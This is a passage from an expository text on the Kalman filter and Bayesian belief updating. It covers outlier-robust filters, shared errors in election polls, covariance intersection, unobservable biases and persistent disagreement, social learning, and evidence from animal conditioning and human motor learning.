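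| 150 | 134.0 (4) | 74.5 (333) |

After a reading of 150, the person barely changes their estimate but becomes very unsure of it. If more high readings follow, this large variance produces a high gain, so the estimate can catch up with a real change. The person doesn't have to decide in advance whether a fault, a jump or a wrong Q explains the high readings.

In a simulation of an object moving in two dimensions, Shen and colleagues found that their filter tracked the object more accurately than rival filters when the assumed law of motion was wrong, especially when the object maneuvered suddenly. When only the measurements were faulty, a filter that gives surprising readings less weight did better. In a simulated atmosphere with 60 variables, two outlier-resistant filters did worse than the ordinary extended Kalman filter because they kept discarding readings that showed a real change. Shen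 and colleagues' filter took 10 to 20 times as long to run as an ordinary one, and its theoretical properties are still poorly understood.

### What the departure from Bayes' theorem gives up

This protection leaves a person whose model is right more uncertain than Bayes' theorem warrants. Even after a reading of exactly 70, the variance is 7.8, while Bayes' theorem gives 4. By the accuracy argument for conditionalization, the method therefore makes sense only for someone who doubts the model.

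The exact version is also not recursive, since, as McLatchie and colleagues point out, there is no simple rule for computing the new belief from the old one and a single new observation. Shen and colleagues get a recursive filter by applying the penalty one reading at a time, but then the order of the readings affects the result even when the temperature is fixed. In the thermometer example, a reading of 70 followed by 150 gives an estimate of 72.8 with a variance of 211, while 150 followed by 70 gives 70.5 with a variance of 39.

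The weights also mean something different. Under Bayes' theorem, a weight of 50% near 60 degrees means the owner thinks there is an even chance that the temperature is about 60. In a predictively oriented belief, it means that about half of the readings look as if the temperature were 60. The owner in the doorway may find that more useful, but the weights now summarize how well the model's options predict and no longer express an opinion about which of them is true.

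These beliefs can narrow even when the model is wrong, so Shen and colleagues' claim that they narrow if and only if the model is right is slightly too strong. McLatchie and colleagues prove that the belief stays wide when a mixture predicts better than any single option. Suppose an owner with only one room assumes R = 200 when R is really 2. The forecasts are already far too wide, and mixing several temperatures would make them wider still, so the belief narrows to one temperature although the model is badly wrong. The forecasts are sure to have the right spread in the long run only if some mixture of the model's options matches the truth exactly.

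### Keeping a set of noise levels

Philosophers and statisticians who work with *imprecise probabilities* handle an unknown Q by representing a person's belief as a set of probability distributions, none of which the person prefers to the others. The woman with the random walk could run one filter for every value of Q from 0.01 to 1. Each filter conditionalizes in the ordinary way, so she still follows Bayes' theorem, and the range of estimates reflects her uncertainty about Q. If all the filters make the same prediction and the reading is 10 above it, their estimates rise by between 0.7 and 5.

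This works only if the set contains something close to the truth, whereas the predictively oriented filter needs no list of alternatives. A very wide set is safe but useless, because if she allowed any Q from zero upwards, the gain could be anything from 0 to 1, and she could conclude only that the best estimate of the quantity lay somewhere between the prediction and the reading. She can narrow the set by dropping values of Q that have given poor predictions, but she then needs a rule for how poor the predictions must be before she drops a value. If she instead weights the values by how good their predictions have been, she again has a single Bayesian belief, which covers both Q and the quantity.

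She also needs a way to choose a gain when she has only a range of values for Q. One cautious policy is to choose the gain that minimizes the worst-case error variance over that range. Here that gain is 0.5, the best gain for Q = 1, and it keeps the error variance at or below 1 for every Q in the range. If Q is really 0.01, her error variance will be 0.67, whereas the best gain for that Q would have given her 0.14.

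## Biased sources and shared errors

Suppose 100 people estimate the same temperature. Each estimate contains an independent error with a variance of 9 and a shared error with a variance of 4, perhaps because everyone relied on the same weather station. Averaging the estimates reduces the variance from the independent errors to 9/100 = 0.09, but the variance from the shared error stays at 4. The total variance is therefore 4.09, which gives a standard deviation of 2.02 degrees.

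A person who knows that each estimate has a total error variance of 13, but assumes that the errors are independent, calculates a variance of 13/100 = 0.13 and reports a standard deviation of 0.36. Their 95% interval contains the true temperature only about 27% of the time. The 100 estimates contain about as much information as three independent ones (13/4.09 is 3.2), and a million would contain hardly more.

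The mistake also makes the person revise their estimate too much. If they had a prior variance of 4 and the average was 5 degrees above what they expected, they would raise their estimate by 4.8 degrees instead of the correct 2.5.

The filter's equations can handle shared error if the noise covariance matrix R contains 13 for each estimate's variance and 4 for the covariance of each pair. Learning that the covariance is 4 is hard because the estimates scatter around their own average with a variance of 9 whether or not they share an error. The argument for the filter as a norm started from the assumption that errors are unbiased and independent.

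### Election polls

Polls are a good test, because many companies measure the same thing and the election then reveals the answer. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 American polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level elections from 1998 to 2014. For a poll of 800 people, pollsters usually report a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points for a candidate's share of the vote, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The typical error was about twice that, 3.5 points, so an accurate margin would have been about 7 points. The 95% intervals contained the result for 73% of Senate polls, 74% of polls for governor and 88% of presidential polls.

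A poll's stated margin of error covers only random sampling error. If the remaining error were independent from poll to poll, averaging would remove it. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues simulated unbiased polls with twice the usual sampling variance and averaged them for each election. The real averages missed by much more than the simulated ones. They estimate that polls of the same race shared an error whose average size, regardless of direction, was 2.1 percentage points for Senate races, 2.3 for governors' races and 1.2 for presidential races. Across all the elections, these errors favored neither party.

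Pollsters share errors because they have trouble reaching the same groups and use similar rules to guess who will vote. The shared errors for Senate and presidential races in the same state and year were also correlated, at 0.50. Bias matters less when measuring only whether a candidate is gaining, because a constant bias cancels when one poll is subtracted from another.

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, for example, Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points on average in races with nearly all votes counted, according to Morris (2026) in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*. (These figures are for the lead over the other party, in which errors are about twice as large as in one party's share.) Democrats did better than their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. If the direction of each miss were an independent coin toss, a split at least that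 lopsided would happen about once in 230 elections. In *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, Stevenson (2026) checked five national pollsters in six close Senate races and found that every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrats.

Morris blames pollsters' models of who was likely to vote, especially those that relied heavily on past voting. In polls by Morris's own organization, people who said they would definitely vote favored Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected national result of 14. This comparison supports the explanation, but Morris notes that it could not detect every kind of bias in who answers surveys.

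### How poll trackers treat bias

Suppose a filter tracks support for a party as a random walk, with polls as the noisy readings. Jackman, in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (2005), adds one more unknown for each polling company, a constant bias called a *house effect*:

support today = support yesterday + random change

poll result = support + house effect + sampling error

Jackman applied the model to 66 polls by five companies before the 2004 Australian election. The model would predict the same poll results if the party's support were 3 points higher every day and every house effect were 3 points lower. The polls alone can therefore show how the companies differ from one another, but not how far they are from the truth as a group.

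Jackman solved this by fixing support on election day at the actual result, 52.7% for the governing Coalition. The estimated biases ranged from almost zero for one telephone pollster to a 5.7-point underestimate of Coalition support for an online poll, with an average underestimate of 2.8 points. Before election day, a forecaster would have had to make an assumption about the biases instead. If they had assumed that the five biases canceled out, they would have put the Coalition at about 50% and predicted a near tie.

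Another option, which Jackman recommends, is to correct each company's polls for its bias at the last election. This works for biases that persist within a company, but the error that all companies share can change direction. In 2026 the polls underestimated Democrats overall for the first time since 2012, so correcting them for the shared error of recent elections would have made them less accurate.

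A poll can also miss the result because opinion really changed after it was taken. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (Tierney and Volfovsky, 2022) separates such changes from bias by running the random walk backwards from the election result. The earlier the poll, the more of its miss can be explained by voters changing their minds. When analysts instead assumed that opinion was constant or moved in a straight line, they could find a bias towards one candidate using the last few weeks of polls and towards the other using a longer period. With the random walk, the estimates of bias hardly depended on the period. They were about 10% smaller than earlier estimates for presidential races and 25% smaller for the Senate, so most of the bias remained.

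### When one report comes back through several people

Reports can also come to share errors after the evidence is gathered, when people repeat what they have heard. Suppose a woman measures a temperature of 78 degrees with an error variance of 4 and tells two friends, who have no other information. Each friend repeats the figure without saying where it came from. Someone who hears "about 78" from all three and treats the reports as independent will calculate a variance of 4/3. The correct variance is 4, because there was only one measurement.

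People can repeat this mistake every time they talk. Suppose two colleagues have independent estimates of 70 and 78 degrees, each with a variance of 4. They compare notes and both correctly move to 74 with a variance of 2. The next day they compare notes again. Each hears 74 from the other, treats it as new evidence and halves the variance to 1. After ten conversations, each believes the variance is about 0.004, although neither has taken a new reading. Their estimate is still 74, but they will now give almost any new reading very little weight.

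If people keep track of who measured what, they can count each measurement once. To combine two estimates that share a known piece of evidence, they can add the two precisions and subtract the precision of the shared evidence. In the second conversation, each colleague has a precision of 0.5, all of it shared, so the total is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the variance stays at 2. This is harder in a large group, where hardly anyone can trace where every opinion came from.

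### Combining estimates with an unknown correlation

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann, whose defense of the filter without normal noise appeared earlier, proposed a method in 1997 for people who cannot trace the evidence. They call it *covariance intersection*. Let a and b be two estimates with error variances A and B. The ordinary rule adds their precisions. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the precisions instead, with a weight ω between 0 and 1:

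1/P = ω/A + (1 − ω)/B

m = P[ωa/A + (1 − ω)b/B]

The variance P is never too small, however the errors are related. To see why, call the errors in the two estimates u and v. The error in m is then

P[ωu/A + (1 − ω)v/B]

The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares. The squared error in m is therefore at most

P²[ωu²/A² + (1 − ω)v²/B²]

On average, u² is A and v² is B, so the expected squared error is at most P²[ω/A + (1 − ω)/B]. The expression in brackets equals 1/P, so the bound is P. This argument does not use the correlation between u and v. If the two estimates are the same rumor heard twice, then A = B = P, so the repetition adds no confidence.

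Covariance intersection loses precision. For a single quantity, the combined precision is a weighted average of the two estimates' precisions. This can't exceed the larger one, so the best choice of ω keeps the more precise estimate and ignores the other. Two estimates with variances of 4 then give a variance of 4, compared with 2 if their errors were independent. For the 100 temperature estimates, covariance intersection gives a variance of 13, or a standard deviation of 3.6 degrees. A person who knew the size of the shared error could report a standard deviation of 2.02 degrees.

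The method is more useful when each estimate is precise in a different direction. Suppose two hikers estimate the position of a hut. One has a variance of 1 for north–south and 9 for east–west, and the other has the reverse. With ω = 0.5, the combined variance is 1.8 in each direction. That is twice the 0.9 they would get if their errors were independent, but much lower than the 9 each hiker has in one direction. Taking north–south from the first hiker and east–west from the second would give a variance of 1 in each direction, but if those two errors were perfectly correlated, the variance along the northeast diagonal would be 2. Covariance intersection guarantees a variance of at most 1.8 in every direction.

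The guarantee depends on accurate starting variances. If both hikers used a map with an error they did not know about, A and B are too small, and P may be too small as well.

### When data cannot separate truth from bias

Engineers call a state *observable* if enough readings without random noise would determine every number in it. The moving object in an earlier section was observable because two position readings determine its velocity. Suppose instead that the state consists of a constant temperature and a constant bias in the thermometer. The observation matrix is H = [1, 1], so each reading measures only their sum, and repeated readings alone can't separate the temperature from the bias.

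Two people read such a thermometer. Both expect 70 degrees and no bias, but the readings settle at 80. One trusts the thermometer and has prior variances of 4 for the temperature and 1 for the bias. The other distrusts it and has prior variances of 1 for the temperature and 4 for the bias. As in the example of the moving object, each person divides the 10-degree surprise in proportion to the variances. The trusting person attributes 4/5 of it to the temperature and concludes that the temperature is 78, while the suspicious person attributes only 1/5 and concludes that it is 72.

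The table shows how they get there if each reading has a random error with a variance of 5 and the readings average 80.

| Readings | Trusting person | Suspicious person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 74.0 | 71.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 77.3 | 71.8 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 77.9 | 72.0 | 5.9 |
| No limit | 78 | 72 | 6 |

The two agents start in agreement, see the same evidence and conditionalize on it correctly, yet their estimates drift apart, and more readings will never bring them together. Each ends up with a variance of 0.8 for the temperature, a standard deviation of about 0.9 degrees, so each regards the other's estimate as nearly seven standard deviations off.

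Checking the innovations, which exposed a wrong Q or R in the previous section, doesn't help here. Both people expect the next reading to be 80, so neither is surprised when it is. No reading from this thermometer can settle their disagreement, although it matters to someone deciding whether to turn on the heating.

Many lasting disagreements may have this form. If a newspaper keeps reporting that crime is rising, a reader who trusts it will believe the reports, and a reader who doesn't will conclude that the newspaper exaggerates. Their conclusions alone don't show which reader, if either, had good grounds for their prior variances.

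### Evidence that separates them

The two people need evidence that depends on a different combination of the temperature and the bias. The simplest source is an instrument known to be unbiased. If its errors have a variance of 1 and it reads 75, the trusting person's estimate moves from 78 to 76.7 and the suspicious person's from 72 to 73.3. After ten readings that average 75, their estimates are 0.7 degrees apart.

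They can also use the suspect thermometer on something with a known temperature, such as melting ice. An election does the same for polls.

Using several thermometers from different makers also reduces the disagreement, provided their biases are independent. If the readings of ten such thermometers average 80 in the long run, and each person trusts each of them as much as the original, the trusting person ends at 79.8 and the suspicious person at 77.1. If the makers all copied the same faulty design, part of the disagreement will remain however many thermometers the two people buy.

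Readings from a single biased instrument are sometimes enough to work out its bias, if the quantity changes in a way that the bias does not. For example, the cooling coffee from earlier loses half its excess over room temperature every ten minutes. Suppose a thermometer shows an excess of 45 degrees and, ten minutes later, 25. The fall of 20 is half the original excess, so the original excess was 40 and the bias is 5. Not every change makes this possible. If a heater raises a room's temperature by exactly 10 degrees, the reading rises by 10 whatever the bias is, so the bias remains unknown. Builders check a spirit level by turning it around, which reverses the effect of the slope but not the effect of a fault in the level.

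### Learning from neighbors about a changing quantity

When people learn from each other about something that keeps changing, old opinions become a source of shared error. *Learning from neighbours about a changing state* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2023; 2018 working paper titled *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment*) analyzes a network of people who each run a Kalman filter. In every period, each person gets a private reading of the current state and sees their neighbors' estimates from the last period. These estimates are useful, but they are partly based on even older estimates, including each other's.

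Suppose many news outlets are estimating a fixed quantity whose true value is 50. They all hear from the same source, which says 60, and each also does its own research. If every outlet gives the source and its own research equal weight, and the research is right on average, their estimates will average 55. A reader who follows thousands of outlets will still be 5 too high, because the source's error is in every report.

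Now suppose that half the outlets are better at research and give it a weight of 0.8. Their average is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 52, while the others still average 55. A reader who knows the weights has two equations:

52 = truth + 0.2 × (source's error)

55 = truth + 0.5 × (source's error)

Solving gives a source error of 10 and a true figure of 50. The reader's estimate is 5/3 of the better outlets' average minus 2/3 of the weaker outlets' average. The weaker outlets get a negative weight because they are the best guide to the source's error. A second combination of truth and bias makes both observable.

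Dasaratha and colleagues prove that the same thing works in large random networks where the state drifts. When people in each part of the network have at least two levels of accuracy, everyone can end up estimating the state almost as well as if they knew the last period's state exactly. If everyone's private readings are equally accurate, the group can do much worse, even though each person sees many neighbors with independent information. For example, suppose 90% of the state carries over each period, the random changes have a variance of 1, and the errors in private readings have a variance of 2. Knowing the last state exactly would give an error variance of 0.67, but in a very large group where everyone sees everyone, their formulas give 0.82.

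Making one person's information worse can therefore help everybody. The researchers also calculated outcomes for the real social networks of 43 Indian villages, with an average of 212 people each. In one version, all private readings had a variance of 2. In the other, the readings of the 8% without electricity had a variance of 5. In most villages, the typical villager with electricity learned better in the second version.

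These results assume that people know how accurate their neighbors are and how those neighbors weigh what they hear, and that they are willing to move away from some of their neighbors' opinions. Small differences in accuracy are also hard to exploit. If the two groups of outlets had weights of 0.52 and 0.50, the reader would have to multiply one average by 25 and the other by −24, which would magnify any remaining error. In the calculations, groups of several hundred people with nearly equal accuracy did much worse than the ideal.

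Dasaratha and colleagues also consider naive people, who treat each neighbor's estimate as an independent private reading, which is double counting again. Such people never come close to the ideal, however large the network, because they give every neighbor a positive weight, so out-of-date information that all the neighbors share stays in the estimate.

### When people's own choices limit what they learn

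So far, the evidence has arrived whatever people did. A firm that wants to know how well its advertising works learns from sales, and those depend on how much advertising it chose to buy. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study this problem with the equation

sales = α + βx + random noise

where x is the amount of advertising, α is what the firm would sell without any and β is the return to each unit. The firm knows that the equation is right and updates its beliefs about α and β exactly as a Kalman filter would, with H = [1, x]. If x never changes, every observation shows the same combination of α and β, and the firm is in the position of the two people with the thermometer.

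In the main example, x units of advertising cost x²/2, so a firm that maximizes its expected profit for the current period sets x equal to its estimate of β. Suppose α and β are both 10, but the firm believes that α is 26 and β is 8. It buys 8 units of advertising and expects sales of 26 + 8 × 8 = 90. Actual sales average 10 + 10 × 8 = 90, so the results match the firm's expectations even though it overestimates its product's appeal and underestimates the effect of its advertising. Its average profit is 58, while the highest possible average is 60.

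A firm in this position still changes x a little whenever its estimate of β changes, but Kaji and colleagues prove that these changes almost never reveal the truth, even in the long run. With each choice, the precision of the belief about β grows by roughly the squared difference between the current x and the average of past choices. When that difference is small, the firm learns little about β, so its estimate hardly moves and its next choice stays close to the average too. The difference behaves like a sum of money that is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.5 at each step, with equal probability. The multiplier is 1 on average, but one step of each kind leaves only 75% of the money. The differences shrink so quickly that the total precision never passes a finite limit.

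In a simulation, 2,000 advertisers began with the same prior, centered on the true values, and differed only in the random variation in their sales. After 5,000 periods, 56% overestimated how much they would sell without advertising and underestimated the return on advertising, while 44% did the opposite.

According to the theorem, the firm's belief about β converges to an incorrect value with probability one. This is less serious than it sounds, because any estimate based on limited evidence will almost certainly be at least slightly wrong. The firm could have predicted this error from the start, though not its direction. Its variance for β also stops falling, so it knows that it remains uncertain. The firm stops gathering the evidence that would improve its estimate, but unlike the person who treated 100 related estimates as independent, it is not overconfident.

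Planning ahead does not fully solve the problem. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) considers firms that value information for its effect on later profits. Such firms do experiment, but as a firm's belief becomes more precise, the value of a further small experiment shrinks along with its cost. The firm eventually experiments too little to learn β exactly, unless it cares about the future fully as much as the present.

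The result depends on the firm's choices being its only source of variation. Kaji and colleagues acknowledge that outside data or required experiments could change it. If the firm that believes the values are 26 and 8 had to alternate between 7 and 9 units of advertising, it would expect average sales of 82 and 98 but see 80 and 100. The difference of 20 for two extra units would show that β is 10. The experiment would lower the firm's profit by an average of 0.5 per period, but using the correct β would then raise profit by 2 above its original level in every later period.

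## Whether people and animals learn this way

Psychologists had a rule for learning from surprises before they borrowed the Kalman filter. In their conditioning experiments, an animal repeatedly meets a cue, such as a light or a tone, and then receives food or a mild shock. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that each cue has a weight, and that the animal expects a reward equal to the sum of the weights of all the cues present. After each trial, the weight of every cue that was present changes by

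α × (reward − expected reward)

The term in brackets is the innovation. The learning rate α is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

The rule explains why a reward does not always strengthen the cue that comes before it. Suppose a light already has a weight of 1, and the animal then gets a reward of 1 after the light and a tone together. The animal expected that reward, so the tone gains no weight. Psychologists call this *blocking*. If the animal has learned separately that the light and the tone each bring a reward of 1, it expects 2 from the pair. When only 1 arrives, both weights fall, even though every trial has ended in a reward. Rescorla demonstrated this effect too.

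### From a learning rate to a gain

*A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2015) treats the weights as a hidden state that the animal estimates, and assumes that they drift as random walks. The observation matrix H has a 1 for each cue that is present and a 0 for each that is absent, so the reward is a noisy measurement of the summed weights of the cues present. An animal that conditionalizes on the rewards then updates its estimates with the Kalman filter, and each cue has its own gain in place of the shared learning rate α.

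The Kalman filter explains *latent inhibition*, which Rescorla and Wagner's older rule cannot. An animal that has often seen a cue without any reward is later slow to learn that the cue predicts one. Under the older rule, the early trials should have no effect, because the animal expects nothing and gets nothing. In the filter, they leave the weight at zero but make the animal more certain that it is zero. Gershman sets the prior variance and the noise variance to 1 and the drift to 0.01 per trial. The gain on the first rewarded trial is then 0.50 for a new cue, but only 0.12 for a cue the animal has seen ten times without reward. A break as long as 50 trials would raise the 0.12 to 0.39, because the weight may have drifted during the break. A delay also weakens latent inhibition in experiments.

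### Learning about a cue that is absent

The filter also tracks how errors in the weights are related. Suppose cues A and B each start with a weight of 0 and a variance of 1, the noise variance is 1, and nothing drifts. The animal gets a reward of 1 after A and B together. The innovation is 1 and its variance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so each gain is 1/3 and both weights rise to 1/3. Each variance falls to 2/3. The covariance falls from 0 to −1/3 because the animal has learned about the sum of the weights but not how to divide it. Later evidence that A is worth more would therefore lower the estimate for B.

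Now A appears alone, and a reward of 1 again follows. The animal expected 0.33, so the innovation is 0.67, with a variance of 2/3 + 1 = 5/3. The gain for A is 2/3 divided by 5/3, or 0.4. The gain for B is −1/3 divided by 5/3, or −0.2. A's weight rises to 0.60, and B's falls from 0.33 to 0.20 although B was absent. This fall in B's weight is called *backward blocking*, and experimenters have observed it. Rescorla and Wagner's rule cannot produce this effect because it changes only the weights of cues that are present.

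| Training | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B together, rewarded | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The same, then A alone, rewarded | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| The same, then A alone, unrewarded | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The last row matches another finding. Animals respond less to a cue that they learned about together with a second cue than to one they learned about alone, but the response recovers if the experimenter then presents the second cue without a reward. Gershman simulates four such recoveries with a single set of variances.

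The direction of these effects does not depend on the variances chosen. After a joint reward, the covariance is negative for any prior variance and any amount of noise, so the gain for the absent cue is negative too. Psychologists had already amended the older rule to let the associative strengths of absent cues change, but they did so to fit the findings, whereas in the filter the change follows from the animal's uncertainty.

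The filter also makes a more easily refuted prediction, that the order of training does not matter if the weights do not drift. Rewarding A alone first and the pair second leaves A at 0.60 and B at 0.20, just as the reverse order does. An animal that showed strong blocking in one order and hardly any in the other would therefore not be following the filter with these settings.

### What the filter leaves out

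If a cue only sometimes brings a reward, animals later learn faster about that cue when it starts to predict something else. The basic filter cannot explain this, because outcomes never affect its gain. Gershman suggests that the animal is also learning the process noise, and raises its estimate after large errors.

The filter also treats each trial as a single moment. Suppose a dog learns that a light brings food, and then that a tone brings the light. It will respond to the tone, although the tone has never come with food. To explain this *second-order conditioning*, Gershman combines the filter with *temporal-difference learning*, in which the animal predicts all its future reward and not just the next one. The surprise becomes

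reward + γ × (value of what comes next) − (value of the present cue)

where γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. The light has value, so its arrival after the tone is a pleasant surprise.

Explaining an experiment by Denniston and colleagues requires both parts of this model. Animals learned that two pairs of cues, A with X and B with Y, each signaled a shock. The researchers then repeatedly presented either A or B without a shock, and afterwards used X to train a new cue, Z. The animals responded more strongly to Z if A, rather than B, had been presented without a shock. Because the filter tracks covariance, learning that A is harmless raises its estimate of how well X predicts the shock, while learning that B is harmless does not. Ordinary temporal-difference learning doesn't track covariance, so it predicts the same response to Z in both cases.

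Gershman's simulations reproduce the direction of such effects but not their size. He leaves testing the quantities to future work, partly because experiments differ in so many details. Some of the findings are also unsettled. For example, his model implies that an animal should respond less to the tone after the light stops bringing food, and experimenters have found this with some procedures but not others.

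### Correcting an inaccurate reach

Experiments on movement make it easier to measure a gain. If a person misses a target by 10 mm and corrects the next aim by 3 mm, the learning rate is 0.3. *How Does Our Motor System Determine Its Learning Rate?* (van Beers, 2012) tested whether people set this rate as a Kalman filter would on every movement. Eight people reached for targets 10 cm away without seeing their hand. In each of three conditions, they made 30 movements to each of 24 targets. Depending on the condition, after each movement they saw exactly where their finger had landed, a cloud of 15 dots scattered around that point, or nothing, in which case they had to rely on feeling where their hand was.

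The first reach for a new target was often far off, which suggests that people began each series quite uncertain. A Kalman filter would therefore start with a high gain and lower it over the next few movements. The table shows how many movements it took for a measure of the initial error to fall by about 63%.

| Feedback | Observed | Kalman filter | Fixed learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
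| Cloud of dots | 1.04 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| None | 1.29 | 0.80 | 1.33 |

People corrected their errors more slowly when the feedback was worse, as the filter requires, but in every condition they were slower than the best-fitting filter. Because people's reaches varied more in distance than in direction, the filter also implied that, with poor feedback, they should correct distance errors more fully than direction errors, but they did not. A simpler model, with one learning rate for each kind of feedback, matched the data.

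With exact feedback, people corrected about a third of an error in distance and 40% of an error in direction. These rates were close to the best possible fixed rates, as were the rates for the cloud of dots, but the rates without visual feedback were not. Van Beers concludes that the brain behaves well on average but does not work out the best correction for each movement. He allows that the learning rate may fall slightly during a series. Konrad Körding and Kunlin Wei had found that people correct more when they are less certain of their own state, but the effect was small.

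A fixed learning rate loses little accuracy except at the start. In the random walk from earlier, with Q = 1, R = 2 and a starting variance of 20, a person who always uses a gain of 0.5 has an error variance of 5.75 after one reading, compared with 1.83 for the filter. After four readings, the variances are 1.07 and 1.01. The person also doesn't have to track a variance and, as van Beers points out, is less likely to overreact to a large error that their aim didn't cause.

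### Why variable movements can mean faster or slower learning

Wu and colleagues found that people whose movements varied more also learned faster, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.45 in two experiments. He, Liang and colleagues (2016) later used a Kalman filter in *The Statistical Determinants of the Speed of Motor Learning* to examine whether this should hold in general. In their simulations, increasing either process noise or observation noise made movements more variable, but more process noise sped up learning while more observation noise slowed it.

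They then ran four experiments with 20 people in each. They occasionally displayed a false result that was shifted away from the true one, and measured how much of the shift people corrected on the next attempt. Each experiment compared a low-variability action with a high-variability one.

| Actions compared | Variability (standard deviation) | Share of the shift corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching at 10° or at 150° | 2.7 or 4.0 mm | 11.3% or 7.2% |
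| Reaching 75 mm or 150 mm | 1.9 or 3.1 mm | 7.1% or 10.0% |
| Shift across or along the movement | 1.4 or 4.6 mm | 19.7% or 22.0% |
| Pressing with a force of 2 or 4 newtons | 0.27 or 0.43 newtons | 33.5% or 41.8% |

More variability went with slower learning in the first experiment and faster learning in the second. In the other two, the difference in learning was not statistically significant. Among 132 people from five earlier studies, the correlation between variability and learning speed was −0.06.

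He and colleagues attribute the results to how well people could see the outcome relative to how well they could feel it. For the two reaching directions, they checked this by having ten other volunteers judge small differences in a cursor's position. The visual error had a standard deviation of 1.41 mm at the 10° target and 1.63 mm at the 150° target. Based on the ratio of their variances, learning could be at most 34% faster at the 10° target if nothing else differed. It was 57% faster, although the margins of error are wide enough to cover the gap. For the two distances, they relied on earlier evidence that people feel their hand's position less precisely when it is further away.

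The filter is compatible with all four results, but this is weak support because it would have been compatible with almost any other results. A better test separates the two kinds of noise within each person. *Individual Differences in Motor Noise and Adaptation Rate Are Optimally Related* (2018) does this for 69 people, using a model that distinguishes noise in planning a movement from noise in carrying it out. An optimal learner should adapt faster when planning is noisier and slower when execution is noisier. The paper reports that people's adaptation rates were related to their noise in the optimal way.

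Measured learning rates can be misleading. According to *Conventional analysis of trial-by-trial adaptation is biased* (2018), the usual calculation mixes the correction of the last error with learning over the whole series. Measured rates can also mislead if people do not correct all errors by the same proportion. Suppose they correct 20% of any error up to 10 degrees, but never more than 2 degrees. If every error is 10 degrees, the average correction is 2 degrees. If half the errors are 0 and half are 20 degrees, the average error is the same but the average correction is only 1 degree. A researcher might wrongly conclude that people had noticed the variability and lowered their gain. *Perturbation Variability Does Not Influence Implicit Sensorimotor Adaptation* (2024) investigates whether earlier findings were an artifact of this kind.

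### Large errors and where they come from

People learn proportionally less from large errors than from small ones, unlike the ordinary Kalman filter. *Sensitivity to prediction error in reach adaptation* (2012) found this by introducing random errors in what people saw and felt while reaching.

Wei and Körding had proposed that an error within the normal range of a person's own movements is probably the person's fault and worth correcting, while a much larger one probably has an outside cause that will not recur. They tested this explanation with errors from about 4 to 58 degrees. *Estimating the Relevance of World Disturbances* (2011) builds it into the filter by multiplying the filter's correction by the probability that the disturbance is relevant to the present movement. A person who learns this way treats a large error much as the owner of the unreliable thermometer treated a reading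 of 150 degrees.

A later model also relies on judging what caused an error, but uses that judgment in nearly the opposite way. *Causal inference, prediction and state estimation in sensorimotor learning* (2025) argues that the automatic part of motor learning corrects for errors it attributes to the outside world, not to the person. It notes that almost no earlier experiment could examine responses to self-generated errors separately. Until experiments routinely do this, the shape of the curve relating correction to error size is poor evidence for either account.

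A model without a Kalman filter can also explain why people learn more slowly from blurred feedback. *Prospective errors determine motor learning* (2015) presents a model in which people learn from the errors they expect to make, and learn faster when each expected error is more similar to the next. Blurred feedback makes these expectations less accurate and therefore less similar, which slows learning without any calculation of variances.

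### Telling real change from noise

Psychologists call the rate at which the world changes *volatility*, and they have tested whether people can tell it from noise. In 2007 Timothy Behrens and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between two options. People's learning rates were higher when the chances of reward kept switching than when they were steady. In 2010 Matthew Nassar and colleagues asked people to predict numbers whose average occasionally jumped. People gave new numbers more weight just after a jump, and less the longer the average stayed the same.

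An experiment that varies only volatility cannot show that people distinguish it from noise. They might learn faster whenever outcomes are erratic, which is the wrong response if the cause is noise. Payam Piray and Nathaniel Daw described this problem in 2021, and in 2024 they reported two large experiments that varied both volatility and noise. Participants had to infer both from the outcomes alone, and they learned faster when volatility was higher and more slowly when noise was higher.

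People can still misjudge how much to adjust their estimates. In *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents*, Jepma, Schaaf and colleagues (2020) showed 35 adults and 25 adolescents aged 12 to 15 ten series of 15 numbers. The numbers in each series varied around a fixed average, with a standard deviation of 4 or 8. Before each number, participants estimated the average and rated how certain they were. The learning rate on each trial was the change in the estimate divided by the difference between the last number and the previous estimate, so the researchers could calculate it without fitting a model.

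For someone with no initial opinion, the best learning rate at the nth number is 1/n, as in a running average. It falls from 1 to about 0.07 by the fourteenth number. Adolescents and adults both lowered their rates as the series continued. After the first few numbers, however, both groups' rates were too high, and the adolescents' were higher than the adults'. Participants were more certain when the numbers scattered less, but they did not adjust their learning rates to the scatter. This combination is correct, because 1/n does not depend on the noise.

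The certainty ratings give some direct evidence for a mechanism like the filter's. When people felt more certain, they changed their estimates less in response to the next number, even when the analysis accounted for how many numbers they had seen. A Kalman filter also fitted their estimates better than models with a fixed learning rate.

The filter that best fit the adolescents had a higher volatility, and Jepma and colleagues conclude that adolescents overestimate how fast the world changes. But the researchers had explained the task and announced each new series, so participants had no reason to expect drift. The adolescents might have expected it anyway, or they might have remembered the earlier numbers poorly and relied more on the latest one. Either would raise the fitted volatility. The 15-year-olds did not differ from the adults, though the groups were small.

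### Choosing between uncertain payoffs

The same participants also chose repeatedly between two options that gave varying numbers of points. In this task, Jepma and colleagues found no evidence that participants updated their expectations as the filter does. People may therefore use different methods for stating an estimate and for making a choice.

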